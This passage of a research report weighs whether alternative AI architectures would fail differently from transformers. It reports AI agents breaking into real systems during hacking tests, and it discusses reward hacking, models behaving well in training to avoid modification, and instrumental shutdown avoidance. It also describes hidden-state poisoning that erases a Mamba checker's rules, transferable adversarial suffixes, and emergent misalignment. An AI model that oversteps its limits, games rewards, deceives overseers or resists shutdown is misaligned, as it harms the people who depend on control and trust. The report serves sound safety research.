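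The models' bias across five subject areas also resembled the bias of human forecasters before ChatGPT existed, with a correlation of 0.87. Five data points are too few to establish much, but the pattern would make sense if the models had learned the bias from human writing. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) likewise attributes similar mistakes among text-generating models to similar data and training procedures.

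### From wrong answers to unwanted actions

A model that gets a chemistry question wrong usually lacks some knowledge or skill. A misaligned model may have both and use them for something its developers didn't want. Models from two companies could share factual errors because they were trained on the same web pages, yet have very different unwanted aims because the companies rewarded different behaviour afterwards. Two models could also miss different questions but share a habit of exploiting loopholes, because both companies rewarded high scores without checking how the models got them.

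The studies are most relevant to checkers, since a shared blind spot can let a dangerous fault through, whether accidental or deliberate. They are less relevant to replacing a misaligned system, where the main question is whether the new system has the same unwanted aims. The safety tests measure judgement more than behaviour. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of answers with human safety ratings, the six frontier judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* had an error correlation of 0.41, about the same as on general questions. This suggests that the models share weaknesses in recognising bad answers, but a model can have such weaknesses without having harmful aims.

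Real incidents offer more direct evidence, as two leading developers had the same kind of failure within a few months of each other. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking ability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that three of its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

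One possible cause is how the companies test their agents. Both companies had given capable agents a hacking task, and in both cases the agents reached real systems outside the test. An agent told to attack might treat a real computer as part of the exercise. A non-transformer agent with the same instructions and the same way out might do so too, and the remedy would be better isolation and clearer limits.

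The other possible cause is what training rewards. METR thought the OpenAI agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked. Reinforcement learning that rewards a model for passing automatic checks could encourage this behavior in any company's model. If so, switching to another developer or architecture would offer little protection unless the rewards changed too.

The incidents can't show how much each cause contributed. They also can't be used to calculate how correlated the errors are, because that would require counting the tests in which one company's agents stayed within bounds and another's did not. Researchers could learn more by putting agents from several developers through the same sealed test, with simulated outside targets and explicit limits. If the agents stopped attacking those targets once the limits were clear, the original set-up would be the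 more likely cause. If they continued, researchers could retrain copies of one model with different rewards and see whether the behaviour changed.

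## Does changing the architecture change the failures?

A funder who pays for a new architecture is betting that some serious failures come from the transformer itself. But most of the standard arguments for expecting misalignment are based on the training data, the reward, or the fact that a system pursues goals at all. Some of these arguments are older than the transformer, which was introduced in 2017.

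### Where each failure comes from

Imitation is the simplest case. A model trained to predict human text scores best when it reproduces what the text contains, including popular mistakes and prejudices. If most people who write about a topic repeat the same myth, the myth is the correct prediction. Any network that predicts the text well enough will learn the myth, whether or not it uses attention, so fixing this requires different data or a different objective.

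Reinforcement learning can reward apparent success, because a developer can only reward what a rater or an automatic check is able to see. In its simplest form, the algorithm moves the weights in the direction

*R*(*y*) · ∇ log *p*(*y*),

where *y* is the model's output, *p*(*y*) is the probability that the model gave to it, and *R*(*y*) is its reward. An output that fools the check has a high *R*, so the update makes it more likely, just as it would for an honest success. The architecture enters only through *p*, which determines what the model tends to try. Two architectures might stumble on different loopholes, but the reward for using a loophole is the same for both.

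Goals can also generalise wrongly. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) considers what happens if training produces a model that is itself an optimiser, meaning that it searches for actions that do well by some internal objective. Training selects models by their behaviour, so it cannot favour the intended objective over another that leads to the same behaviour on the training cases. Suppose an agent earns a reward for reaching the exit of a maze, and the exit is always green. "Reach the exit" and "go to green things" earn the same reward until the agent is put in a maze with a red exit. The most worrying case in the paper is a model that has the wrong objective and understands that it is in training. It might behave well to avoid being modified and stop doing so once that threat had passed.

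This argument depends partly on the network's design, but not on attention. Hubinger and colleagues thought learned optimisers were more likely in models with a large capacity, a bias towards simple solutions, or a memory that lets a search continue from one step to the next. A state-space model has such a memory, so the argument gives no reason to think it is safer than a transformer.

Avoiding shutdown is an instrumental aim, meaning a system adopts it because it helps with almost any goal. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off if it were powerful enough. He said his reasoning covered neural networks, theorem provers and expert systems. Nick Bostrom gave the claim its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he lists self-preservation, stable goals, better thinking, better technology and more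 resources as aims that would serve a wide range of final goals.

The argument rests on a short calculation. If a system achieves its goal with probability *p*ₐ while it is running and *p*ₛ after a shutdown, then avoiding the shutdown raises its chance of success by *p*ₐ − *p*ₛ, which is positive for most goals. This holds however the system works inside, but it assumes that the system pursues a goal over time, foresees the shutdown and can act to avoid it. A model that answers one question and stops has little to gain from staying on. The argument therefore wouldn't apply to a new kind of AI that wasn't a goal-seeking agent, or to a transformer that nobody had turned into an agent.

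An adversarial input is one altered, often only slightly, to make a model err. According to *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), such inputs exist for every class of machine-learning model. One explanation is that models rely on patterns that predict the right answer in the training data but are easy for an attacker to change. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier evidence that different models tend to learn similar patterns of this kind, which would mean that part of the fragility comes from the data. The network's architecture can add other weaknesses.

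Hidden reasoning is the one failure on the list for which the architecture is central. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it, but the text may leave out what decided the answer. Rewards contribute to this, since a model that loses reward for mentioning its shortcuts may learn to leave them out. A transformer also has a fixed number of layers, so it can take only a limited number of steps in a row before it produces a token, and longer chains of reasoning must pass through the text. A new architecture that updated its internal state many times before writing anything would remove that limit and could make the failure worse.

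### Two architectures trained on the same text

If these arguments are right, a transformer and a non-transformer trained on the same data should share many failures. Researchers can test part of this by comparing Pythia, a family of transformers from the research group EleutherAI, with Mamba, the best-known family of state-space models. Both were trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text.

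Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, looked for matching features in two very small models, Mamba-130m and Pythia-70m. They used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that break a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each ideally standing for one concept. They ran both models on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia and recorded where each feature was active. For each of Mamba's 12,288 features, they searched Pythia's 32,768 for the closest match, scoring each pair by

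*J* = (tokens where both are active) / (tokens where at least one is active).

They counted a feature as aligned if its best match scored above 0.35, and 12,285 of the Mamba features (99.98%) did.

That percentage is much weaker evidence than it sounds. The best match scored only 0.41, meaning that both features were active on fewer than half of the tokens where either was. Nagaraj and colleagues derived the cut-off from the scores themselves, which all lay between 0.23 and 0.41, and they had no baseline from random pairs. Two unrelated features that were each active on 52% of tokens would also score 0.35. Features should be active far less often than that, but only a baseline could show how much of the score is due to coincidence. Pythia's larger set of features also gave each Mamba feature more chances to find a match. The two models may have nearly identical concepts or only loosely similar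 ones.

In *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) used several measures to compare larger models. They compared two transformers, Pythia-1.4B and Falcon-7B, with state-space models of the same size, Mamba-1.4B and FalconMamba-7B, and with Jamba2, a hybrid. They collected about 500,000 representations, which are the lists of numbers a layer produces for each token. In the transformers, much of the variation in these representations ran along a single dominant direction, while in the state-space models it was spread more evenly. In the hybrid, the dominant direction grew stronger after each attention layer and weakened over the Mamba layers that followed. This is good evidence that attention causes the difference, because the change happened within one network trained on one set of data.

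At a finer scale, the architectures were much more alike. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz compressed each layer's representations into a limited number of dimensions and measured how much the model's predictions worsened. Across layers, the damage to Pythia and Mamba correlated at 0.86 with 64 dimensions and 0.91 with 512. They also listed the ten nearest neighbours of each of 10,000 tokens in both models. In layers at similar depths, the lists overlapped heavily, whereas unrelated models would share about 0.1% of neighbours. Pythia's local structure already resembled Mamba's after 4% of its training, well before its overall layout had settled.

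These measurements leave out the running state inside Mamba's layers, where its memory differs most from a transformer's. Like the studies of wrong answers, they are also more relevant to shared mistakes than to shared aims.

### Do capable models become more alike?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks converge on a common representation of reality as they grow more capable, even when their architectures, data and objectives differ. If this is right, an alternative architecture would come to resemble mainstream systems as it became good enough to replace them, making it a weaker hedge against shared failures.

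The evidence depends on how researchers measure similarity. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) quotes Huh and colleagues' own remark that one common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), showed only "a very weak trend of alignment". In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two ways larger models can look more alike without being so. First, CKA gives even unrelated representations a positive score. This score grows roughly in proportion to *d*/*n*, where *d* is the number of dimensions and *n* the number of inputs, and larger models have more dimensions. Second, larger models have more layers, and researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. The best match tends to be higher by chance when there are more comparisons.

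To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs to remove any real correspondence, repeated the procedure, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. The convergence in overall layout largely disappeared. Models still placed the same inputs near each other, but the distances between those inputs differed from model to model.

Wu and Khosla's results in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) appear to contradict this, mainly because they used a stricter test. They measured whether two models rank the distances between sentences in the same order, which is stricter than checking whether the models have the same neighbours. Across 16 language models, they found agreement of about 0.53 for all pairs of sentences, but only about 0.10 when they restricted the comparison to each sentence's closest neighbours.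 In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) make the general point that findings on convergence conflict partly because researchers use criteria of different strength.

Part of the similarity probably comes from developers using similar data and tasks. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small networks and controlled how much their data and tasks overlapped. In one experiment, both networks saw the same images of coloured shapes and digits, but one might learn to name the shape and the other the digit. The more the labels had in common, the more similar the representations became. Overlap in data had a similar effect, and overlap in both had the strongest. Li and colleagues didn't test architecture as a cause, so their results don't show how its effect compares. But the results suggest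 that a funder could get different representations by paying for different data and tasks, without a new architecture.

### Mistakes that differ between architectures

Models with similar representations can still behave differently. Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2024), in *Do Robot Snakes Dream like Electric Sheep?*, gave transformers, recurrent models and hybrids 20 tests of hallucination, the tendency to produce false or unsupported statements. Neither transformers nor the alternatives hallucinated more overall, but transformers did better on one test and the alternatives did better on another.

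PopQA tests recall of obscure facts. FalconMamba scored 0.7 out of 100 on it, compared with 17.5 for the transformer Falcon, and the recurrent hybrid RecurrentGemma-9B scored 16.0, compared with 18.2 for the transformer Gemma2-9B. In MemoTrap, the model must finish a well-known proverb with an unusual ending, so a model that falls back on memory fails. FalconMamba scored 58.8 on this test and Falcon 38.9, while RecurrentGemma-9B scored 43.4 and Gemma2-9B 34.4. In both pairs, the transformer did better on PopQA and worse on MemoTrap, which is the kind of difference a funder hedging against shared failures hopes for.

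However, the differences may not come from the architecture, because the paired models were trained differently. Mamba and Pythia, which were trained on the same data, did not show the pattern. Huang and colleagues suggest that it emerges only with more data, since those two models were trained on 300 billion tokens and most of the others on more than a trillion. The pattern may instead come from differences in the data, in which case it would disappear in any well-matched pair.

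An attack on the memory of state-space models is a clearer case of a weakness that depends on architecture. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, found that certain short passages can overwrite much of what Mamba's running state holds about earlier text. A transformer can still look back at that text. They asked questions about scientific abstracts and scored the answers on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). Mamba-2.8b averaged 0.24 without an attack and about 0.09 with one, a fall of 62%.

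The score of the matched transformer, Pythia-2.8b, did not fall in this way, but it started at only 0.03 and could hardly have dropped. SmolLM3, a transformer of about the same size that was further trained to follow instructions, is better evidence. It scored 1.00 without an attack and at least 0.98 with one. Jamba-1.7-Mini, a much larger hybrid, withstood the simple attacks but collapsed under some stronger ones.

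If a Mamba model served as a checker, an attacker might use a passage of text to erase from its memory the rules it was supposed to enforce. The same passage would probably not affect a transformer running beside it, so the two would seldom fail together for this reason. But the Mamba model would also add a weakness that a pair of transformers would not have.

### Flaws that pass from one model to another

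Systems can also share a flaw because one learned from the other. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from training data with no visible connection to it. For example, a "teacher" model that has learned to favour owls writes sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers starts to favour owls too. Alex Cloud and colleagues, who demonstrated the effect, attributed it to the starting weights the teacher and student shared. If only models with the same starting weights were at risk, almost any independently developed system would be safe.

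Later results conflict with earlier ones. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tried to pass three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models, in both directions, and concluded that none transferred. When OLMo was the teacher, for instance, the Qwen student named the tiger in 2.6% of answers, down from 8.4% before training.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find transfer between different models, though it was far weaker than between copies. They trained many students under varied settings and counted those that preferred the animal more strongly than any control student did.

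| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Pythia models with the same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia models with different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Trying many settings makes weak effects easier to find, which may be why Tang and colleagues found one and Blank and colleagues did not. Transfer was more consistent when the student learned from the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next token, a technique developers use to train small models from large ones. With this technique, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

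Pythia and OLMo differ in design, but they and Qwen are all transformers. A state-space model trained from scratch shares no weights with a transformer teacher, so it may be harder to influence through unrelated data, but these experiments don't test that. They also tested only harmless traits. Still, the results are another reason to keep a mainstream model's outputs out of a new system's training data.

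Emergent misalignment is a more worrying way for a flaw to spread through a model. A model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad advice in one field, starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared models that had learned from different harmful data sets. Three of the five attention heads (the separate attention units within a layer) most closely associated with the misbehaviour were in the same places in every model. A state-space model has no attention heads, so the misbehaviour would have to involve other parts of the network, but it might arise just as easily.

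Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before the harmful fine-tuning could predict which questions it would later answer badly. This suggests that the bad answers depend partly on what the model learned in earlier training, and a non-transformer might learn the same things. No one appears to have tested whether narrow fine-tuning has the same broad effect on state-space models.

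Attacks can also carry over, even when neither model learned from the other. An attacker can develop an adversarial input on a model with public weights and then use it against a commercial one. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* lists a decade of studies in which such inputs worked across architectures and kinds of data. Those studies show that a new architecture doesn't guarantee protection. To value one as a hedge, a funder would need to know how often an attack that defeats a leading transformer also defeats a state-space model with comparable safety training. That rate doesn't seem to have been published.

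### What a new architecture could change

A different architecture can plausibly make systems fail on different cases when the failure involves memory, retrieving earlier text or an attack on the network's structure. It helps much less when the failure comes from the data or the reward.

| Failure | What would have to change | Evidence from other architectures |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating faults in human text | Data or objective | Similar hallucination overall, with large differences on some tests |
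| Exploiting the reward | Reward and the checks behind it | No matched comparison known |
| Pursuing a goal that generalised wrongly | Objective and variety of training cases | No matched comparison known |
| Avoiding shutdown | Whether the system pursues lasting goals | No matched comparison known |
| Giving way to adversarial inputs | Data, safety training and architecture | One weakness specific to state-space models, and some attacks that cross architectures |
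| Reasoning out of sight | Architecture and reward | No matched comparison known |

The gaps are in the rows that matter most for misalignment. Filling one need not be expensive. Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid were trained in nearly the same way, so researchers could give both the same reinforcement learning with a known loophole in the scoring and record the tasks on which each model exploited it. If each model did so on 10% of tasks, and both did so on the same task about 1% of the time, the failures would be independent. If both did so on the same task about 10% of the time, the architecture would have made no difference.

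The experiment would also need two copies of Olmo 3 trained from different random starting weights. Even those copies would not exploit the loophole on exactly the same tasks, so the effect of the architecture would be only how much more Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid differ from each other than the two copies do. Olmo Hybrid keeps attention in a quarter of its layers, so a small effect would not rule out a larger one in a network without attention. Tests on small models could also show little about shutdown avoidance, because it depends on the ability to plan.

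## Neural alternatives to the transformer and their adoption by mainstream models

Researchers have developed several neural alternatives to the standard transformer, mostly to make AI cheaper or more capable. State-space and linear-attention models replace the transformer's attention mechanism. Diffusion language models usually keep the transformer but work on a whole passage at once. The world models that Yann LeCun favours predict abstract descriptions of events instead of words. LeCun is unusual in making safety a large part of his case for them.

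### A running state in place of attention

A state-space model replaces the transformer's growing store of keys and values with a fixed-size list of numbers, the state, and updates it as each token arrives. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, write the update for one layer as

*h*ₜ = *A*(*x*ₜ) ∘ *h*ₜ₋₁ + *B*(*x*ₜ),

where *x*ₜ represents the current token, *h*ₜ is the state after the layer has read it, and ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. The gate *A*(*x*ₜ) sets how much of each old entry survives, and *B*(*x*ₜ) is what the new token adds. The layer then computes its output from the state and the current token.

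In Mamba-2, a later version of Mamba, the state is a matrix *H*. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, give its update as *H*ₜ = *a*ₜ*H*ₜ₋₁ + *b*ₜ*u*ₜᵀ and its output as *r*ₜ = *H*ₜᵀ*c*ₜ. Starting from an empty state and substituting repeatedly gives

*r*ₜ = Σᵢ (*c*ₜ · *b*ᵢ)(*a*ᵢ₊₁ ⋯ *a*ₜ) *u*ᵢ.

Each earlier token contributes its content *u*ᵢ, weighted by how much the state has faded since and by how well the current reading direction *c*ₜ matches the direction *b*ᵢ in which the layer stored that content. The match *c*ₜ · *b*ᵢ plays the same role as the query-key product in attention, so the two designs are more similar than their names suggest, although Mamba-2 doesn't access the earlier tokens individually.

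That last difference reduces the computation and memory needed for long texts. For a text of 100,000 tokens, one attention unit makes about 5 billion comparisons, while a state-space layer makes 100,000 updates. Doubling the text raises the number of comparisons to about 20 billion but only doubles the number of updates. The state-space layer's memory also stays the same size as the model generates text, whereas the transformer's store of keys and values grows with every token.

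Linear attention reaches a similar design from the other direction, by rewriting attention so that a fixed-size state can replace the growing store. Moonshot AI's version, Kimi Delta Attention, updates its state *S* by a rule that *Stuck on "A"* (2026) gives as

*S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ Diag(*α*ₜ)(*I* − *β*ₜ*k*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ) + *β*ₜ*v*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ.

Here *α*ₜ sets how fast old contents fade and *β*ₜ sets how strongly the layer writes. If *β*ₜ is 1, the key *k*ₜ has length 1 and nothing fades, then multiplying the new state by *k*ₜ gives *S*ₜ₋₁*k*ₜ − *S*ₜ₋₁*k*ₜ + *v*ₜ = *v*ₜ. In this case the layer replaces whatever it held under that key with the new value. If a text moves a meeting from Tuesday to Thursday, a layer that only added new values would hold a blend of both days.

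A fixed state makes some tasks easier and others harder. Sarrof and colleagues proved that a two-layer state-space model can recall the most recently stored value in a text of any length. Transformers often fail at this task when the text is longer than those in their training. Sarrof and colleagues also proved that Mamba cannot reliably determine whether a long string contains an odd or even number of ones. In *Achilles' Heel of Mamba*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that Mamba has difficulty matching a sequence with its reverse, which a transformer does easily. They traced the problem to a step that blends neighbouring tokens before the state-space part receives them.

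Those differences are in memory. The rest usually stays the same, including the training text, next-token prediction, post-training and the software around the model. In *Technologies on Effectiveness and Efficiency*, Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025) emphasise the advantage of efficiency with long inputs. That gives a funder no direct reason to expect a state-space model to have better aims.

### Writing a passage in several passes

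An ordinary language model writes one token after another and can't go back. A diffusion language model starts with a rough or empty passage and improves all of it over several steps. In the commonest kind, training hides a random share *t* of the tokens in a text, and the network learns to predict the hidden ones from the visible ones on both sides. The training loss is the average of

(1/*t*) Σ −log *p*(hidden token | visible tokens),

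where the sum runs over the hidden tokens and the factor 1/*t* stops heavily hidden texts from dominating. To write an answer, the software begins with every position hidden. The network guesses all of them, the software keeps the guesses with the highest probability and hides the rest again, and the process repeats until no gaps remain. A 1,000-token answer might take 100 passes instead of 1,000, though each pass has to process the whole passage. Some versions can also hide a token again after filling it in, which lets them correct earlier choices.

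Unlike state-space models, diffusion language models change the training objective and usually keep the transformer architecture. LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model from 2025, is a transformer in which each token can use the tokens after it as well as those before it. Its training text was similar to that of other language models and contained the same common mistakes.

Developers promote diffusion mainly for its speed and its ability to revise. The ability to revise might also help safety, since a monitor could inspect a draft of the whole answer and stop the process before it finished. But the early drafts are mostly gaps, and the network may do much of its computation between drafts without producing reasoning that a person can read. Gap-filling also gives attackers a new option, because they could supply pieces of a harmful answer for the model to complete, so that it never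 reaches the point where an ordinary chatbot would begin to refuse.

### LeCun's world models and their guardrails

LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, wants to change more of the standard approach. A network trained to predict every pixel of a video would use much of its capacity on details such as fluttering leaves. His joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), proposed in *A path towards autonomous machine intelligence* (2022), avoids this by predicting a summary. One encoder turns the input *x*, perhaps the first part of a video, into a representation *s*ₓ. Another turns the continuation *y* into *s*ᵧ. A predictor then estimates *s*ᵧ from *s*ₓ, and training reduces the distance between the estimate and the real *s*ᵧ. Giving every input the same representation would make that distance zero, so developers have to add a rule that prevents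 it.

A system could use such a predictor to plan. It would start from the current situation *s*₀, predict the result of each possible action with *s*ₜ = Pred(*s*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ), and search for the actions that minimise

Σₜ [*T*(*s*ₜ) + *G*(*s*ₜ)],

where *T* measures how far the task is from completion and *G* is the total penalty from the guardrails. LeCun (2023) calls this objective-driven AI and describes reasoning and planning as energy minimisation, meaning a search for whatever gives the lowest cost. A robot's guardrails might, for example, penalise fast arm movements while it holds a knife near people.

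LeCun's safety argument contrasts objective-driven systems with chatbots. Safety training makes a chatbot less likely to give harmful answers, but an unusual prompt can still draw one out. An objective-driven system would check its guardrails every time it planned, however the user phrased the request, and later training couldn't alter them because people would have fixed them in advance. The system would still break a guardrail if doing so improved its task score by more than the penalty, for example by 12 points against a penalty of 10. Designers would have to make the penalties very large or exclude such plans outright.

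JEPA replaces next-token prediction, adds other kinds of data such as video, and uses hand-set objectives instead of the usual rewards. It can still use attention, as Meta's image and video versions do in their transformer encoders. Of the three alternatives, JEPA changes the most where misaligned aims are likely to arise, so in theory it is the most promising hedge.

Steven Byrnes replies in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the design leaves the hardest part unspecified. LeCun's paper puts the basic objectives in an "intrinsic cost" module, which computes a single number for the system's discomfort and stays fixed as the system learns. He suggests including hunger, pain, curiosity, and pleasure in human company and praise. Byrnes points out that a robot with a cost for a low battery has a reason to ensure that nobody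 can stop it from recharging. Removing hunger and pain wouldn't be enough, because the system may need curiosity to learn, and almost any other goal gives it a similar reason to seek control.

Nobody knows how to write the kinder objectives as code. In one possible method that Byrnes works through, people label video frames according to whether the humans in them are happy, in pain or praising the AI. Developers then train a network on the labels, freeze it and put it in the cost module. A robot that kept people drugged and grateful might score very well under this method. The frozen network could misjudge scenes unlike those in the labelled video, and the critic, a second network that learns to estimate future costs, could misjudge plans unlike any the system had tried.

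Planning makes these errors more dangerous because the search picks the plan with the lowest score, even if that score is wrong. Suppose one plan in a million is harmful but wrongly gets the lowest possible score. A search through a hundred random plans has about a 0.01% chance of including such a plan, while a search through ten million will almost certainly find one and choose it. Freezing the cost network keeps later training from corrupting it but also preserves its mistakes.

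*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes about the hierarchical version of JEPA, concedes that the design is not provably safe but adds that training on human feedback isn't either. That is a fair point when the alternative is meant as a hedge, because it only has to fail on different occasions. But Byrnes's objection suggests that both paradigms could fail for the same reason. Both would probably rely on a learned score in place of what people want, and if the labels came from similar people looking for similar things, both scores could miss the same problems. LeCun's approach looks strongest where people can state the guardrail precisely, such as a limit on a robot's force or speed, and it is much harder to write a cost function that penalizes deception.

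### How the new layers entered commercial models

JEPA has remained fairly separate from mainstream language models, but some of these models now use state-space and linear-attention layers. Tan and colleagues report that Jamba, a 2024 hybrid, had about seven Mamba layers for each attention layer. Larger companies soon released their own hybrids.

The table's counts for Nemotron-H, Kimi Linear and Qwen3.5 come from *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026). The Qwen3-Next counts come from *CRANE* (2026), the Nemotron 3 Nano counts from *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026), and the Kimi K3 counts from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

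| Model | Developer | State-space or linear-attention layers | Full-attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H, 56 billion parameters | NVIDIA | 54 | 10 |
| Qwen3-Next | Alibaba | 36 | 12 |
| Kimi Linear | Moonshot AI | 20 | 7 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | NVIDIA | 23 | 6 |
| Qwen3.5, largest version | Alibaba | 45 | 15 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 69 | 24 |

NVIDIA used few attention layers to gain speed. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) explains that such a model can serve more text on the same hardware because its Mamba-2 layers need only a constant-size state. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) extends the design to 550 billion parameters. Moonshot AI reports on its own site that K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Kimi, 2026).

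Hybrid models usually have three linear layers for each attention layer, a compromise between efficiency and recall. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), Moonshot AI compared several ratios by perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better). The three-to-one mix scored 5.65, while attention alone scored 5.77. A one-to-one mix scored 5.66 but needed twice as many attention layers, and a seven-to-one mix scored 5.70. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) found the same trade-off in other designs. General language modelling hardly changed with the ratio, but recall improved as the share of attention layers rose. On a recall test where full attention scored about 0.42, models without any attention layers scored between 0.1 and 0.35, while most three-to-one designs came close to 0.42 or passed it.

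A comparison by Merrill and colleagues suggests why developers use hybrids instead of dropping attention altogether. At a billion parameters, a model made only of Gated DeltaNet layers had a prediction error of 0.921 on question-answering text, slightly better than a transformer's 0.933. The model without attention was thus competitive, at least at that size and on that measure, but a three-to-one hybrid of the two did better than both, at 0.914. A company has no commercial reason to keep developing the pure version once the hybrid outperforms it.

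### A return to full attention

The Chinese company MiniMax, by contrast, dropped its hybrid design. MiniMax-Text-01 mixed full attention with a linear variety called Lightning Attention, but all 62 layers of its successor, M2, use full attention. Haohai Sun, who led M2's pre-training, explains the decision in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* The hybrid had looked as good as full attention on the standard tests of the time, but at a larger scale it had clear deficits in multi-hop reasoning, which requires combining several separate facts. The team devised a substitute test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention, but they didn't know whether the result would hold at still larger scales or whether the design had other hidden faults. The software for linear attention was also less mature, and its calculations were more sensitive to rounding.

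For M2, MiniMax also tried sliding-window attention, in which many layers can use only nearby tokens. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that on a test of finding common words, both versions scored 99 with 32,000 tokens of text, but with 128,000 tokens full attention scored 90 and the sliding-window version 72. This is evidence against sliding-window attention, which is a different shortcut from the one MiniMax had abandoned. The drop may also be due more to the conversion than to the design, since MiniMax changed the layers partway through pre-training. Sun writes that important attention patterns form early and that further training barely alters them.

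MiniMax is still pursuing cheaper attention. VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that the company's next model would use sparse attention, which keeps the earlier tokens but consults only some of them (*MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism*). DeepSeek-V4.1 also uses a compressed form of sparse attention, according to the *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026). Tan and colleagues compared 11 high-performing models with downloadable weights and found that their designs varied, but that direct retrieval of earlier tokens was still important among them.

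All these examples come from developers who publish their designs. The companies with the leading closed models don't disclose their architectures in comparable detail. In its 2023 technical report, OpenAI described GPT-4 as a transformer-style model and withheld further architectural details, citing competition and safety. Tan and colleagues mark inadequately documented models as undisclosed. A government that funded a state-space model as an alternative to the leading closed models would therefore not know whether they already contained state-space layers.

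### What adoption does to the hedge

Mainstream developers who adopt a new component train it with the kinds of data and rewards they already use, and under the same deadlines. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Nano on about 25 trillion tokens, including text in 15 languages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. Its Mamba-2 layers will have learned from much the same text as other companies' attention layers.

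The inheritance is even more direct when developers convert an existing transformer. *Stuck on "A"* describes converting a small Qwen3 transformer by replacing 21 of its 28 attention layers with Kimi Delta Attention. Tan and colleagues describe several conversion methods that train the new layers to reproduce the old network's internal activity or its outputs. Even with three-quarters of its attention layers replaced, such a model starts with much of what the transformer learned, including its faults. Even hybrids that developers train from scratch keep some transformer-like structure, as Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found in Jamba2.

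Adoption can also make a system a worse backup even as its own failure rate falls. The dissimilar system in the earlier example failed on 20% of cases, but it and the mainstream system failed together on only 4.4%. If its developers switched to a standard hybrid and the usual training, its own failure rate might fall to 10%, but its errors could become as correlated with the mainstream system's as the similar system's were. Joint failures would then rise to 6.4%. A funder who looked only at the backup's own failure rate would think the project had succeeded.

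Meanwhile, mainstream models are getting stronger. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports Moonshot AI's claim that K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's. The company credited Kimi Delta Attention and several other changes, so the new layers' share of the gain is unknown, but such faster progress is a drawback for anyone who funds alternatives to reduce risk. The new layers can also become a shared weakness. *Empowering Hybrid Attention Models on NPUs* (2026) notes that both Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash, from another Chinese developer, use Kimi Delta Attention, so an attack that corrupted its running state might work on both.

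If a new component were safer, its adoption in every leading model would reduce the danger from all of them, even if nobody ever switched to a backup. The backup programme in the earlier example cut the chance of harm from 20% to 18%. If another programme had a 50% chance of producing a component that everyone adopts and that removes a quarter of the danger, it would cut the chance of harm from 20% to 17.5%, even though the component is far less effective than the backup.

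That comparison's assumption of even odds of adoption is doubtful. Developers adopted linear layers because they made models cheaper or more accurate. A component that made models safer but somewhat slower would spread as widely only if laws or customers demanded it. It would also have to fix a flaw that somebody had already identified, whereas a separate system might protect against flaws nobody had thought of, provided it stayed separate. A funder who wanted that protection could require a project to avoid attention layers, use its own data and raters, and never train on a transformer's outputs, but the project would then have to give up the hybrids' gains in recall and accuracy.

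## Neurosymbolic systems and the faults they inherit

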